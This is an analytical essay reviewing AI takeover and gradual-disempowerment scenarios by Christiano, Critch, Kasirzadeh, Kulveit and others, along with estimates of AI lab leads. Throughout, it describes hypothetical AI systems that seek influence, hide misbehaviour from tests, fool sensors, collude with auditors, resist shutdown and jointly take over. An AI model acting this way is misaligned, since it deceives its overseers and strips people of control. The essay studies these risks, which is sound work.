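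Kokotajlo described two ways one company might still get there. It might do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff that lasts several years. Or it might gain control of its own government through lobbying and activism that AI makes much more effective, without having to fight it. Christiano had already agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others and win a war easily. His scepticism about companies matters less if a company can take over a major power from within.

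We can check the 30% figure with a rough calculation. Let h be the share of the field's discoveries that the leader makes and keeps secret, and s the speed-up. After t years, the leader's secret discoveries equal h × s × t years of the whole field's progress at the old pace. This lead reaches 30 years when t = 30 / (h × s).

| Share made and kept secret | Time needed if progress is 10 times as fast | Time needed if progress is 100 times as fast |
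|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 years | 3 years |
| 30% | 10 years | 1 year |

This assumes that the leader starts level with its rivals, and that the rivals publish everything but never learn the leader's secrets. Even with these assumptions, which favor the leader, 30% is enough within a few years only if progress is several dozen times as fast.

If a secret lasts one year on average before leaking, the hoard stops growing once it contains about a year's worth of secrets. For a leader with a 30% share, that equals three years of progress at the old pace if research runs at the lower speed, and 30 years if it runs at the higher one. Kokotajlo's claim that spying won't speed up along with research is therefore important to what remains of his argument.

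### Leads in 2026

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of how long leads in AI last. According to Epoch, 17 models took the top position between February 2024 and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks, or 0.13 years. Before that, OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for 352 days, and no later model has led for 100 days.

This counts individual models, and a company's new model often overtakes its own earlier one. By Epoch's scores, four OpenAI models (o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro) held the top spot in turn from April to November 2025, so the company led for about seven months. Its lead in Kokotajlo's sense, the time that rivals need to reach the leader's present level, was shorter. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, and the first model from another company to beat it, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, followed 103 days (0.28 years) later. Some differences between the top models' scores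 are within the margin of error, and Epoch notes that several leads would be longer if it ignored those differences.

Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, were further behind. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Its method counts an open model as caught up when the scores are too uncertain to separate it from the closed one. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. The average gap was eight points, which is about seven months of progress at Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year for leading models.

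The lag differs on other tests. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on an index from another testing firm, Artificial Analysis. By then, the best closed model was well ahead of both, and it was too early to know how long open models would need to match it. The lag was about seven months on a furniture assembly test described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

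The gap between countries is similar. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones late in 2026, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to follow. The last column of the table shows how much faster progress would have to be than in the industrial era for each lead to equal 30 industrial-era years.

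| Lead | Length | In years | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median model at the top of Epoch's index | 7 weeks | 0.13 | about 220 times |
| GPT-5, until another company beat it | 103 days | 0.28 | about 110 times |
| Closed models over open ones | 4 to 6 months | 0.33 to 0.5 | 60 to 90 times |
| United States over China | 6 to 7 months | 0.5 to 0.6 | 50 to 60 times |
| GPT-4 | 352 days | 0.96 | about 30 times |
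| United States over China, without following | 13 to 14 months | 1.1 to 1.2 | about 27 times |

Several of these leads are within Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years, but they aren't necessarily decisive, because the range applies to a world where progress has already sped up 10 to 100 times. His correction means today's leads probably wouldn't survive that speed-up. For example, a seven-month lead that consists of a fixed stock of secrets shrinks to three weeks when progress becomes 10 times as fast.

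ChinaTalk's figures also give an idea of how much of a leading lab's advantage leaks to its rivals. The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which past experience suggests should put them about 13 months ahead. The think tank IFP estimates that Chinese labs close half of that gap through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. The evidence for this estimate is thin. Labs can also catch up by waiting a few months to buy the same training data for much less, and some secrets spread through theft or gossip.

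American companies are trying to stop this. Anthropic says its new defences have reduced the data that distillers can harvest by 90% to 99%. ChinaTalk doubts this will be enough. A company can hide its model's reasoning, but customers who use the model for programming still see the code it writes and many of the steps it takes, and rivals can learn from those. If the defences did work, the American lead might roughly double over time. Even then, it would equal 30 years of industrial-era progress only if progress were more than 25 times as fast as it was in that era.

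### What the test scores leave out

Epoch dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models private for months. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. If American labs held new models back for another six months, Chinese labs would seem to catch up on the published rankings, but they would also have to wait six months longer to learn from those models. The true gap might stay the same or widen. So if companies kept their new models private, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, the rankings would stop showing their lead around the time it began to matter.

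Kokotajlo's model leaves out leads in computing power, which spies can't steal the way they can steal ideas. If AI systems come to do most of the research, each lab's share of new discoveries could depend largely on its share of the chips. The American labs' 16-fold advantage gives them about 94% of the two groups' combined computing power, but it is split among several competing companies. A share of 30% or more therefore looks much easier for a country to reach than for a company, unless one company pulls ahead or its government merges several of them.

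The figures for China also show how little we can infer about power from a score. In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reported a performance gap of around 3%, the lowest on record. A month later Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the lag could reach nine months. These claims are closer than they sound, because eight points on Epoch's index are only about 5% of a leading model's score but about seven months of progress. Neither a percentage gap nor a lag in months measures how much more the better system could do in a war or in a factory.

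The scores leave out some sources of power. China, for example, generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this can't make up for China's shortage of advanced chips, which is a good reason not to expect Chinese models to overtake American ones soon. But in a long conflict, electricity and factories would matter a great deal even if the other side had better models, which makes it harder to turn a lead in AI into control of the world.

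But a short lead in one ability can matter more than the general scores suggest. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* calls Anthropic's Claude Mythos the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns, and says people expect China to match it within months. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could find software vulnerabilities by itself. In June, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

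Anthropic let its partners use the model to find and fix software flaws before the public release. A hostile owner could have kept the flaws secret and used them to attack. It would have had to act within months, before others found the same flaws or built similar models. Nobody has shown that breaking into computers would be enough to take over the world, but this kind of advantage doesn't require a general lead of 30 years.

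Step 2 is a good description of the present. The leading American companies are a few months apart, and Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers behind them. Kokotajlo's original argument doesn't refute the step as a forecast, since faster progress alone gives nobody a decisive lead. The forecast would be wrong if one company or state did a large share of the research and kept it secret while progress became dozens of times faster. Automated research could create these conditions at once, because a lab with enough chips could run most of the world's AI researchers in secret.

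Even a lasting balance between rival AI systems wouldn't ensure that people stay in control of any of them. By the time of his review, Kokotajlo had come to think that the most plausible disaster was a version of a scenario by Christiano in which many automated systems fail together, rather than a single runaway leader.

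## Christiano and Critch on slow failure among many AI systems

The scenario that Kokotajlo came to favour is the second half of *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), written two years earlier. Christiano imagined a world where steps 1 and 2 hold, with AI improving over several years and companies and states using it everywhere, and told two stories in which people lose control anyway. He rejected the picture of one hostile AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

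### Getting what can be measured

Part I argues that an AI system can learn by trial and error to do almost anything that people can score quickly. If a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice, it can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is harder to score whether a message helped Bob decide if he *should* vote for Alice. Similarly, reducing reported crimes is easier than preventing crime. Christiano expects AI to widen the gap between people's ability to achieve goals that are easy to measure and their ability to achieve goals that are not.

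In Christiano's scenario, companies raise their profits, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints, eventually by hiding their failures and pressuring people who complain. Investors own more and more on paper, while their advisers persuade them that their money is changing the world. People notice some of this and correct the measures, which works for a while. But the systems become so complicated that only AI can correct them, and that AI also learns from something easy to measure.

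In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano explained why people would lose track. AI systems would be fast, there would be very many of them, and they would have seen far more data about their own field than any person. Today people usually have to understand a field quite well before they use AI in it, but AI could take over that work too.

The failure in Part I is gradual throughout. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people get richer for a while and any country that slows down falls behind. By the end, human values are one fairly weak force among many. Taken literally, that is close to partial disempowerment.

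But Christiano did not expect this situation to last. In the comments on his essay, he called its closing line about the far future misleading. He expected a takeover by force to follow soon, perhaps after about a year, mostly because technology would be advancing extremely fast by then. He focused on the slow stage because he thought it offered the last chances to prevent the disaster.

### A shock that sets off linked failures

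Part II is about AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training tries out a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking system would score well because pleasing its trainers is a good way to gain influence. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. One reason to expect them is that influence is useful for many different goals. However, training changes systems gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before any system is clever enough to fake it.

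Testing can make the remaining danger harder to see. Suppose 100 systems misbehave crudely and 10 hide their misbehaviour well. If tests remove 90% of the first group but only 10% of the second, 10 crude systems and 9 of the others remain. Visible accidents become much rarer, but nearly all the systems that hide their misbehaviour are still in use.

For years these systems do useful work, though occasionally one fails badly. An automated company might disappear with its customers' money, or a police system might seize resources to avoid being shut down. People deal with such cases, but they come to depend on AI so heavily that society could no longer recover if many systems failed together. After that point, an influence-seeking system may gain more from a collapse than from continuing to behave well.

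The collapse probably begins with a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems malfunction, which worsens the disturbance and exposes other systems to conditions unlike any in their training. Those systems fail too, and frightened people add to the confusion. Christiano also describes a quieter version in which military leaders give an order, the machines ignore it, and any attempt to respond runs into the same problem.

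In this scenario, people come to depend on AI gradually but lose control of it abruptly. Step 3 of the argument, that systems fail separately, can be false here even if the systems come from different companies and have different goals. One shock changes what each system can gain, so they can fail together without a joint plan.

Ordinary computer infrastructure already has cascading failures. *When AI agents misbehave* (Woods, 2025) gives the example of an October 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in which a local breakdown interrupted critical services for many apparently unrelated users. Engineers could repair the damage because nothing was working against them. The failure described in Part II would require a similar cascade and also machines that resist repair, and a cloud outage is not evidence that machines would resist.

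Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questioned whether the systems would let the collapse happen. Those with the most influence would also have the most to lose, so they would have reasons to police one another. He pointed out that every head of government could stage a coup on the same day, but that doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that many military commanders seized power for themselves during China's warlord era without much coordination. AI systems might also act because they expected people to take their influence back. Ngo then narrowed his objection to systems as powerful as today's companies, which he thought would find it difficult to bring about such a catastrophe against opposition. He thought it would be fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

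A later reader complained that the story leaves unclear which shocks people could recover from. It is also unclear whether the AI systems would need to control armies or only power and water, and how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from shutting them down one by one. This gap matters for judging severity because the same chain of failures could cause a month of disruption or a total catastrophe, depending on the answers.

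### Whether a partial loss could last

Carl Shulman, who also researches AI risk, argued in the same comments that intermediate outcomes are unstable. If people have fairly well-aligned AI, they can use it to build better-aligned AI and undo earlier damage. If they have lost the power to undo it, their position gets worse until they have lost nearly all control. Small initial differences would therefore grow until the future was near one extreme or the other.

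Shulman did describe an exception, in which AI systems might take over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems and robot army stayed under human control. If neither side could conquer the other, the world would remain divided between human and machine states. This would be a partial disempowerment on an enormous scale, and it depends on a lasting military balance.

Christiano's own estimates also point towards two peaks. In 2019, his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that failures of alignment would make the future 10% or 20% worse on average. An average loss of 20% could mean a certain loss of a fifth of the future's value or a 20% chance of losing everything. Christiano's view is closer to the second, since he thought the worst possible failure of alignment would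 destroy nearly all of that value.

Shulman's argument is about where the world ends up, so it doesn't rule out large disasters from which people recover. A society could go through several terrible accidents on the way to either extreme. But Christiano gives a separate reason to expect few of them. He wrote that there may be no medium-sized warning shots if people are good at stopping small failures.

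### Critch's production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story with no sudden collapse. His "Production Web" is a slower relative of the Flash economy and has six main steps:

1. Companies adopt AI assistants that do most of a manager's job. Firms that refuse fall behind, so the assistants spread to nearly every industry.
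2. The most automated firms make deals faster than the rest and trade more and more with one another. Together they supply materials, buildings, electricity and robot-made goods, and no longer need anything from outside firms.
3. One of them develops an AI engineer that can improve the AI managers. Within a few years most of these firms have replaced their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
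4. Banks run by people are too slow, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need. Goods are so cheap that nobody can prove the harm to consumers that antitrust law requires.
5. Even the firms' boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them.
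6. The firms have less and less need to please people. As in the Flash economy, they eventually use up things that humans need to survive, such as oxygen.

No AI system plans a takeover in Critch's scenario. He also varies the details to show that they matter little. Engineers might lose their jobs before managers do, or banks might automate and keep up. Governments might demand detailed reports, but then firms move to countries with looser rules, and strict countries have to relax theirs or lose importance. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone who gets distracted catches up with the others. Competition similarly keeps the economy heading in the same direction even if one company is fixed or closed.

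In this story, having many competing systems, which step 2 treats as a protection, helps cause the failure. The firms may run different software with different flaws, but they all face the same pressure to produce faster, so theirs is a common-cause failure. The story also has no medium-sized disasters. Until quite late, people have more houses, food and goods than ever, and the first unmistakable disaster may already be irreversible.

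### Objections to Critch's story

In an exchange under the post, Christiano asked why the firms would end up pursuing production. If an AI chief executive did what its shareholders wanted, it would pay them, tell the board about the danger and work as hard to secure oxygen as electricity. Critch answered that the boards give up control. Regular meetings with the AI slow a company down, so each board tells its AI to check in less often. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement. Small departures from what people want then add up. Christiano replied that an AI which keeps its board happy while knowingly leading it to its death is a central example of misalignment.

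He also doubted that competition would squeeze people out so quickly, since keeping them alive and comfortable costs a rich economy little. Christiano estimated that if most owners reinvested 99% of their income and one group reinvested only 95%, that group's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the loss is smaller, about 31%. These figures are a strong reply to the idea that spending on human needs is fatal in itself, but they assume that nobody takes the group's property by force.

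Shulman objected on political grounds. A few powerful states can regulate companies and invade small countries, and they have done both for much weaker reasons than avoiding their own extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would know that they were about to die along with everyone else. A bargain looked feasible to Shulman because so few governments would need to agree to it. Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10% chance to a race this century in which two or more cultures gradually gave up control of their technology until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance to a takeover by a single power.

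A later review on the post's page criticised the assumption that businesses always adopt the most efficient method. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against automation. Such delays would give governments more time to act, though they wouldn't remove the pressure.

Critch's story describes a believable way that slow progress and many competing AI systems could lead to extinction without any AI gaining a decisive lead. It works best as a counterexample. It is less convincing as a forecast because it requires both badly aligned AI and years in which governments fail to cooperate while they could still prevent extinction.

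### What researchers expected in 2020

The survey that Clarke and Martin cited dates from August 2020, between the two essays. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett (2021) sent questions to 135 people in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies. Assuming an existential catastrophe due to AI, respondents divided the probability among five scenarios and "other". The table gives Clarke and Martin's later summary of the average answers.

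| Scenario | What people lose, in the survey's description | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system quickly dominates the world ("Superintelligence") | Nearly everything of value in the future | 16% |
| Christiano's Part I | Some influence over the future, permanently | 18% |
| Christiano's Part II | Their lives, or all influence over the future | 16% |
| War made worse by AI, or deliberate misuse | Not specified beyond an existential catastrophe | 26% |
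| Other | Not specified | 25% |

The 26% for war and misuse is doubtful. The survey reports that each of the five scenarios averaged between 15% and 18%, so war and misuse together should come to at least 30%. The 26% may be what remained after subtracting the other averages from 100%.

Respondents also disagreed more than the averages suggest. Almost two thirds gave at least three scenarios 10% or less each, but every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. 69% said they now thought the Superintelligence scenario less likely than when they entered the field, possibly because they had come to expect other disasters first.

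The question was very broad because the survey's definition covered any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by handling AI differently. One reader noticed that this technically included a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built one. The authors agreed that they should have been clearer and advised readers to treat the results with caution.

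The respondents were also unusually close to the subject. *Astral Codex Ten*'s *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* mentions an earlier survey in which technical AI researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 7%, while people in more speculative fields, such as the philosophy of AI, said around 20%. The 2020 survey, which recorded specialists' worries two years before ChatGPT, did not include that question. Its respondents were asked to assume that such a catastrophe had happened, so their answers don't show how common smaller disasters would be.

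### Whether small disasters would help

Christiano thought people might need a clear warning shot before they paid for expensive precautions. Clarke and Martin added that companies would stop deploying systems that caused worse and worse accidents unless competition were unusually intense. On this view, a few early disasters could make the future much safer.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, however, describes smaller, connected disruptions that gradually push society past critical thresholds. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that even much weaker AI belongs in discussions of existential risk. For instance, if AI advisers mislead politicians or flood the news with false reports, they harm the institutions that would have to respond to the next failure.

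A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose ten serious AI disasters would occur one after another unless one of them was total, and the first has a 2% chance of being total.

| Effect of each survived disaster | Chance that one of the ten is total |
|---|---|
| People learn, and the next risk is half as large | 4% |
| No effect | 18% |
| Society is weaker, and the next risk is one and a half times as large | 96% |

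Real disasters would to some extent both warn people and weaken their ability to respond. An automated company that steals its customers' savings would probably be a useful warning, because the harm is obvious and courts and parliaments could still act. A failure that corrupts the police, the news or the army is more likely to weaken the response. The break-in at Hugging Face and the other agent incidents of 2026 were closer to the first example, because they left institutions intact and people could investigate.

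Even a prompt response can fail if people fix only the symptom. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes such a failure in a world where society is more competent, and alignment harder, than he expected. In one episode, an AI-run factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People find out, add more sensors and penalise collusion. Similar repairs work for years, but they also train the systems to look good to the sensors, and eventually the systems can fool all the sensors at once.

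A warning is therefore most useful if it leads people to limit what AI systems control until they understand why the failure happened. Doing this first puts people at a disadvantage, and both Christiano and Critch expect competitors to exploit it. In Critch's story there may be no early disaster to learn from, so people would have to give up some of their new wealth based only on an argument.

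## Kasirzadeh and Kulveit on harm that builds up without a takeover

Critch's story has almost no disasters before the last one, but the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a world in which cyberattacks, false news and mass unemployment each do limited damage for years before civilisation collapses for good. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover.

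Ord expressed the traditional, decisive view when he wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". In Bostrom's example, a single superintelligent AI causes the whole catastrophe by taking over the world's resources to make paperclips. In Kasirzadeh's alternative, many AI systems do harm in different parts of society, and none of them could end civilisation alone. She compares this to climate change, where each emission is minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly.

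An accumulative catastrophe needs limited disasters along the way. Its early years could therefore look like a continuum of severity, with many small disasters and a few large ones. A long record of accidents that people survived would fit both Kasirzadeh's account and the more hopeful one, so it couldn't show that the worst disaster will also be survivable.

### How a society becomes easier to break

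Kasirzadeh's scenario takes place in 2040. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Governments watch their citizens so closely that many censor themselves.

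Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable, and riots follow. People who no longer trust the news or each other obstruct efforts to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also begin to fail. Each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

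The method behind the scenario is systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. It follows a disturbance through four stages:

1. Something small goes wrong, such as a software bug in one AI model.
2. The effects spread along connections, for example to other systems that use the model's output.
3. They grow, because each failure overloads other parts or feeds back to where it started.
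4. At a critical threshold, the whole system changes abruptly.

Kasirzadeh applies this to the economy, politics and the military. In politics, for instance, citizens resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it, and democratic institutions weaken each time.

Kasirzadeh leaves simulations to future work, but a standard model of cascades illustrates what a gradual loss of resilience can do. In this model, each failure causes a certain number of further failures on average. The table assumes a very large network in which that number varies randomly around the average (a Poisson distribution).

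| Average further failures per failure | Chance that one failure leads to a cascade of 100 or more that eventually stops | Chance that it leads to a cascade that never stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1.7% | 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 1.6% | 18% |

When the average is 0.5, large cascades practically never happen. As the network weakens, large but limited cascades become more common. Once the average is slightly above 1, nearly every cascade either dies out early or spreads through the whole network. The same slow weakening can produce something like a continuum of severity for a while and two peaks afterwards. People living near the threshold would get serious warnings, but the sizes of past disasters would be a poor guide to the size of the next one. The model also leaves out the repairs that real societies make between failures. If people repaired things faster than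 new harms weakened them, the average would never reach 1.

### Whether the trigger makes the ending abrupt

Kasirzadeh compares the threshold to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure. In her scenario, the collapse begins suddenly after weaknesses have built up for years. Part II of Christiano's essay describes a similar pattern, and neither scenario depends on a jump in AI capability.

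The trigger still matters less than the single AI does in a decisive catastrophe. Stopping the paperclip maker in time prevents the catastrophe, but stopping one cyberattack on a fragile society leaves it open to another shock that can cause the same harm later. If a large enough shock has a 20% chance of happening each year, the next one comes after five years on average. Preventing the first attack then helps only if people use that time to make society more robust. This is why Kasirzadeh wants many bodies to monitor how harms add up in different sectors, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system.

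Kasirzadeh gives weaker reasons for thinking that the loss would be permanent. She acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 quickly became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere, but economies and supply chains recovered from it. Connections also allow less damaged regions to help the others. The loss would be permanent only if no region could ever rebuild, and the wars at the end of the scenario would probably have to cause most of the damage that prevented rebuilding. She herself claims only that the collapse could be irreversible.

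Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, offers a related account that assumes steps 1 and 2 of the hopeful argument. In this scenario, no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI has unlimited ambitions. AI still causes several harms at once, and they make one another worse. For example, if disinformation and cyberattacks would each do 10 units of damage alone, together they might do 50. Bales thinks the combined harm could cause an existential catastrophe, or could itself be one without a separate trigger.

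The paper's aim is modest. It compares its method to the way NASA looks for plausible failures before a mission, and it deliberately leaves out benefits, such as AI that strengthens computer security more than it helps attackers. This is a sensible way to find dangers, but it doesn't show how likely they are.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss that could be permanent even without a collapse. They say that economies, cultures and states serve people, though often not very well, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting or choosing what to buy. They think it may matter even more that these institutions need human labour and thought to function. A government that starves its citizens soon lacks workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could do all of that work, this limit on bad government would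 disappear, and we have never seen a society without that limit.

In this argument, as in Critch's story, companies and states adopt AI because those that refuse fall behind. The argument doesn't require AI systems to seek power or plan together. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi adds an assumption he thinks the paper should have stated, that owners will increasingly let their AI systems act without supervision, as Critch's boards do. If he is right, legal ownership of an AI doesn't guarantee control over what it does.

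Consumer spending makes up about 70% of America's GDP, and payments for labour have made up about 60% for over a century. People earn money by working, and their spending largely decides what the economy produces. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. AI might be able to do the complex work too. If it did, wages would largely disappear, and most people would have less influence over production. The change could reinforce itself before it was complete, because families and companies have less reason to pay for training in jobs they expect AI to take over.

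**Culture.** Ideas compete for attention, and some spread even though they hurt the people who hold them. In the past, an ideology that destroyed its followers died out with them. If AI systems came to write, recommend and consume most content, a very harmful idea could survive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes turned into an emotional and hostile character called Sydney. Users and newspapers wrote about Sydney, their texts became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. This has done little harm, but it is a piece of culture that AI systems reproduce easily.

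**The state.** Governments need taxes, officials and soldiers, and over time this has given them reasons to educate people and grant them rights. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. AI could replace them, and it could help the police stop protests before they start. The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, a country that lives mainly on outside income such as oil money and tends to be less responsive to its citizens. This evidence is mixed, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But Norway's government still depends on Norwegian workers and officials, and a fully automated state would not.

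Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people have less and less say, though they may be richer than ever. This can resemble the scenario in Part I of Christiano's essay, and whether it could stay partial is a separate question. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either form can end in total disempowerment, and the relative form can do so even if everyone lives comfortably.

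### How a loss in one area spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture can make each other worse through the same connections that might let a healthy one correct a bad one. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both governments and public opinion. A company that profits from replacing people with AI would have similar reasons to lobby against limits on AI, and its profits would pay for more lobbying.

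Fixing one problem can also create another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. That makes up for lost wages for now, but people then depend on a government that no longer needs their work. If it later stops caring what they want, they have little to bargain with. Giving a government power over AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation carries a similar risk.

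"Gradual" may still mean only a few years. thezvi mentions one summary of the paper that put the process at five to ten years, and he thinks the point of no return could come sooner. He also quotes an early 2025 estimate by the researcher known as Davidad that an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away and extinction 10 to 20. If so, humanity could lose control for good while everyday life still looked normal.

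Kasirzadeh, Bales and Kulveit all describe worlds with gradual progress and many actors where the outcome can still be total. If even one of their stories is possible, steps 1 and 2 make harm intermediate only if people also notice the harm accumulating while they can still reverse it. The stories don't show that a total outcome is likely, and most of the dispute about Kulveit's version is over whether it is.

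### Davidson and Greenblatt: somebody would keep power

Tom Davidson, who also modelled takeoff speeds, finds much of the argument unconvincing. He writes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that its most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power.

Davidson objects to the economic part of the argument because people who lose their wages can still own assets. If humans own the companies and AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to humans. If AI systems earn wages, competition between huge numbers of copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the copies, or governments could tax the wages. Davidson expects people to influence culture through what they choose to watch and read, as long as they have most of the money. He also expects people who let AI exploit their weaknesses to do visibly badly, so others would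 avoid copying them.

Davidson's argument about the state resembles Shulman's reply to Critch. A few dozen people lead the most important governments and AI companies, and if alignment works, truthful AI advisers can warn them. These leaders would then have little reason to keep competing until they lost everything themselves. Davidson guesses that a scenario where alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

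Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion. He argued that some people could stay in control even if people didn't cooperate. Shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their own power, and with well-aligned AI they could foresee threats to that power and act. He also pointed out that keeping people alive is cheap, since food for everyone costs only about 1% of today's world output. He didn't claim that such a world would be pleasant, and he still considers power grabs and deadly conflicts serious dangers, but he distinguishes them from a slow loss of control by all humans.

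If a small group keeps control of the future forever, humanity as a whole hasn't lost it, so the outcome isn't total, but nearly everyone else could still be permanently powerless. Ord counts a permanent, dystopian dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, and Bales adopts his definition. People who hope for intermediate severity presumably mean a better outcome than this.

### The replies

In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit replied that much depends on what "aligned" means. An AI may do what its developer wants and still serve a government or company rather than the people in it. If a government's AI is loyal to the state as an institution, he argued, officials may end up only approving its decisions. If it is loyal to the president personally, the country is moving toward dictatorship. He also doubted that formal power would keep its value. British officials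 still act in the name of the King, who has very little say in what they do.

Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew the same could happen to them. On this reading, the history of monarchy resembles a violent takeover followed by prudent surrenders elsewhere. That seems a fair correction to Kulveit's example, although it gives no reason to trust that a formal title secures real power.

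Kulveit's argument about culture was stronger. Davidson treats people's wishes as deciding which culture succeeds, but culture also shapes those wishes. Kulveit mentioned anonymous accounts in India and Pakistan that influence political debate in the United States and even what Elon Musk thinks, although the people running them have almost no money by comparison. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture, whereas Musk doesn't own those accounts. Ownership helps only if the owners want something better than attention and profit, and one of Kulveit's co-authors noted that people already produce clickbait for money.

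The authors also defended the economic argument. Ownership depends on a state that protects it, so people who live on investments rely more heavily on that state. Someone who loses their savings today can usually find work, but after full automation they might starve. Another co-author thought leaders could knowingly give up control. A ruler might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards, and rivals who refused such deals might fall behind.

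The paper's central mechanism is that the economy, culture and state reinforce one another. Davidson asked why, if all three start in reasonable shape, they don't keep one another healthy. A small model with invented numbers shows how much the answer matters. Suppose people lose 3% of their remaining influence in each area every year. Losses in the other two areas could leave that rate unchanged, raise it by 0.1 percentage points for every 1% of influence already lost there, or lower it by the same amount because people fight back.

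| Influence left after | Areas don't affect each other | Losses spread | People fight back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 74% | 62% | 82% |
| 20 years | 55% | 26% | 76% |
| 30 years | 41% | 8% | 73% |

In the last column, people's influence settles at 70%, a partial disempowerment. The three columns are fairly close after ten years, so we might not be able to tell from early data which of these worlds we live in. That weakens Davidson's suggestion that people can wait and respond to the problem as it appears.

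Greenblatt and his critics also disagree about what people must give up to stay in control. Greenblatt thinks it is mostly a one-time loss. If people who keep control start with half the world's resources and give up a fifth of what they have, their share falls to 44% and stays there. If their resources instead grow at 90% of their rivals' rate forever, their share falls to 33% by the time the rivals have grown 1,000-fold, 20% after a million-fold increase and 6% after a trillion-fold one. A lasting disadvantage matters far more in the long run, but people would still have a long time to notice it and agree on rules.

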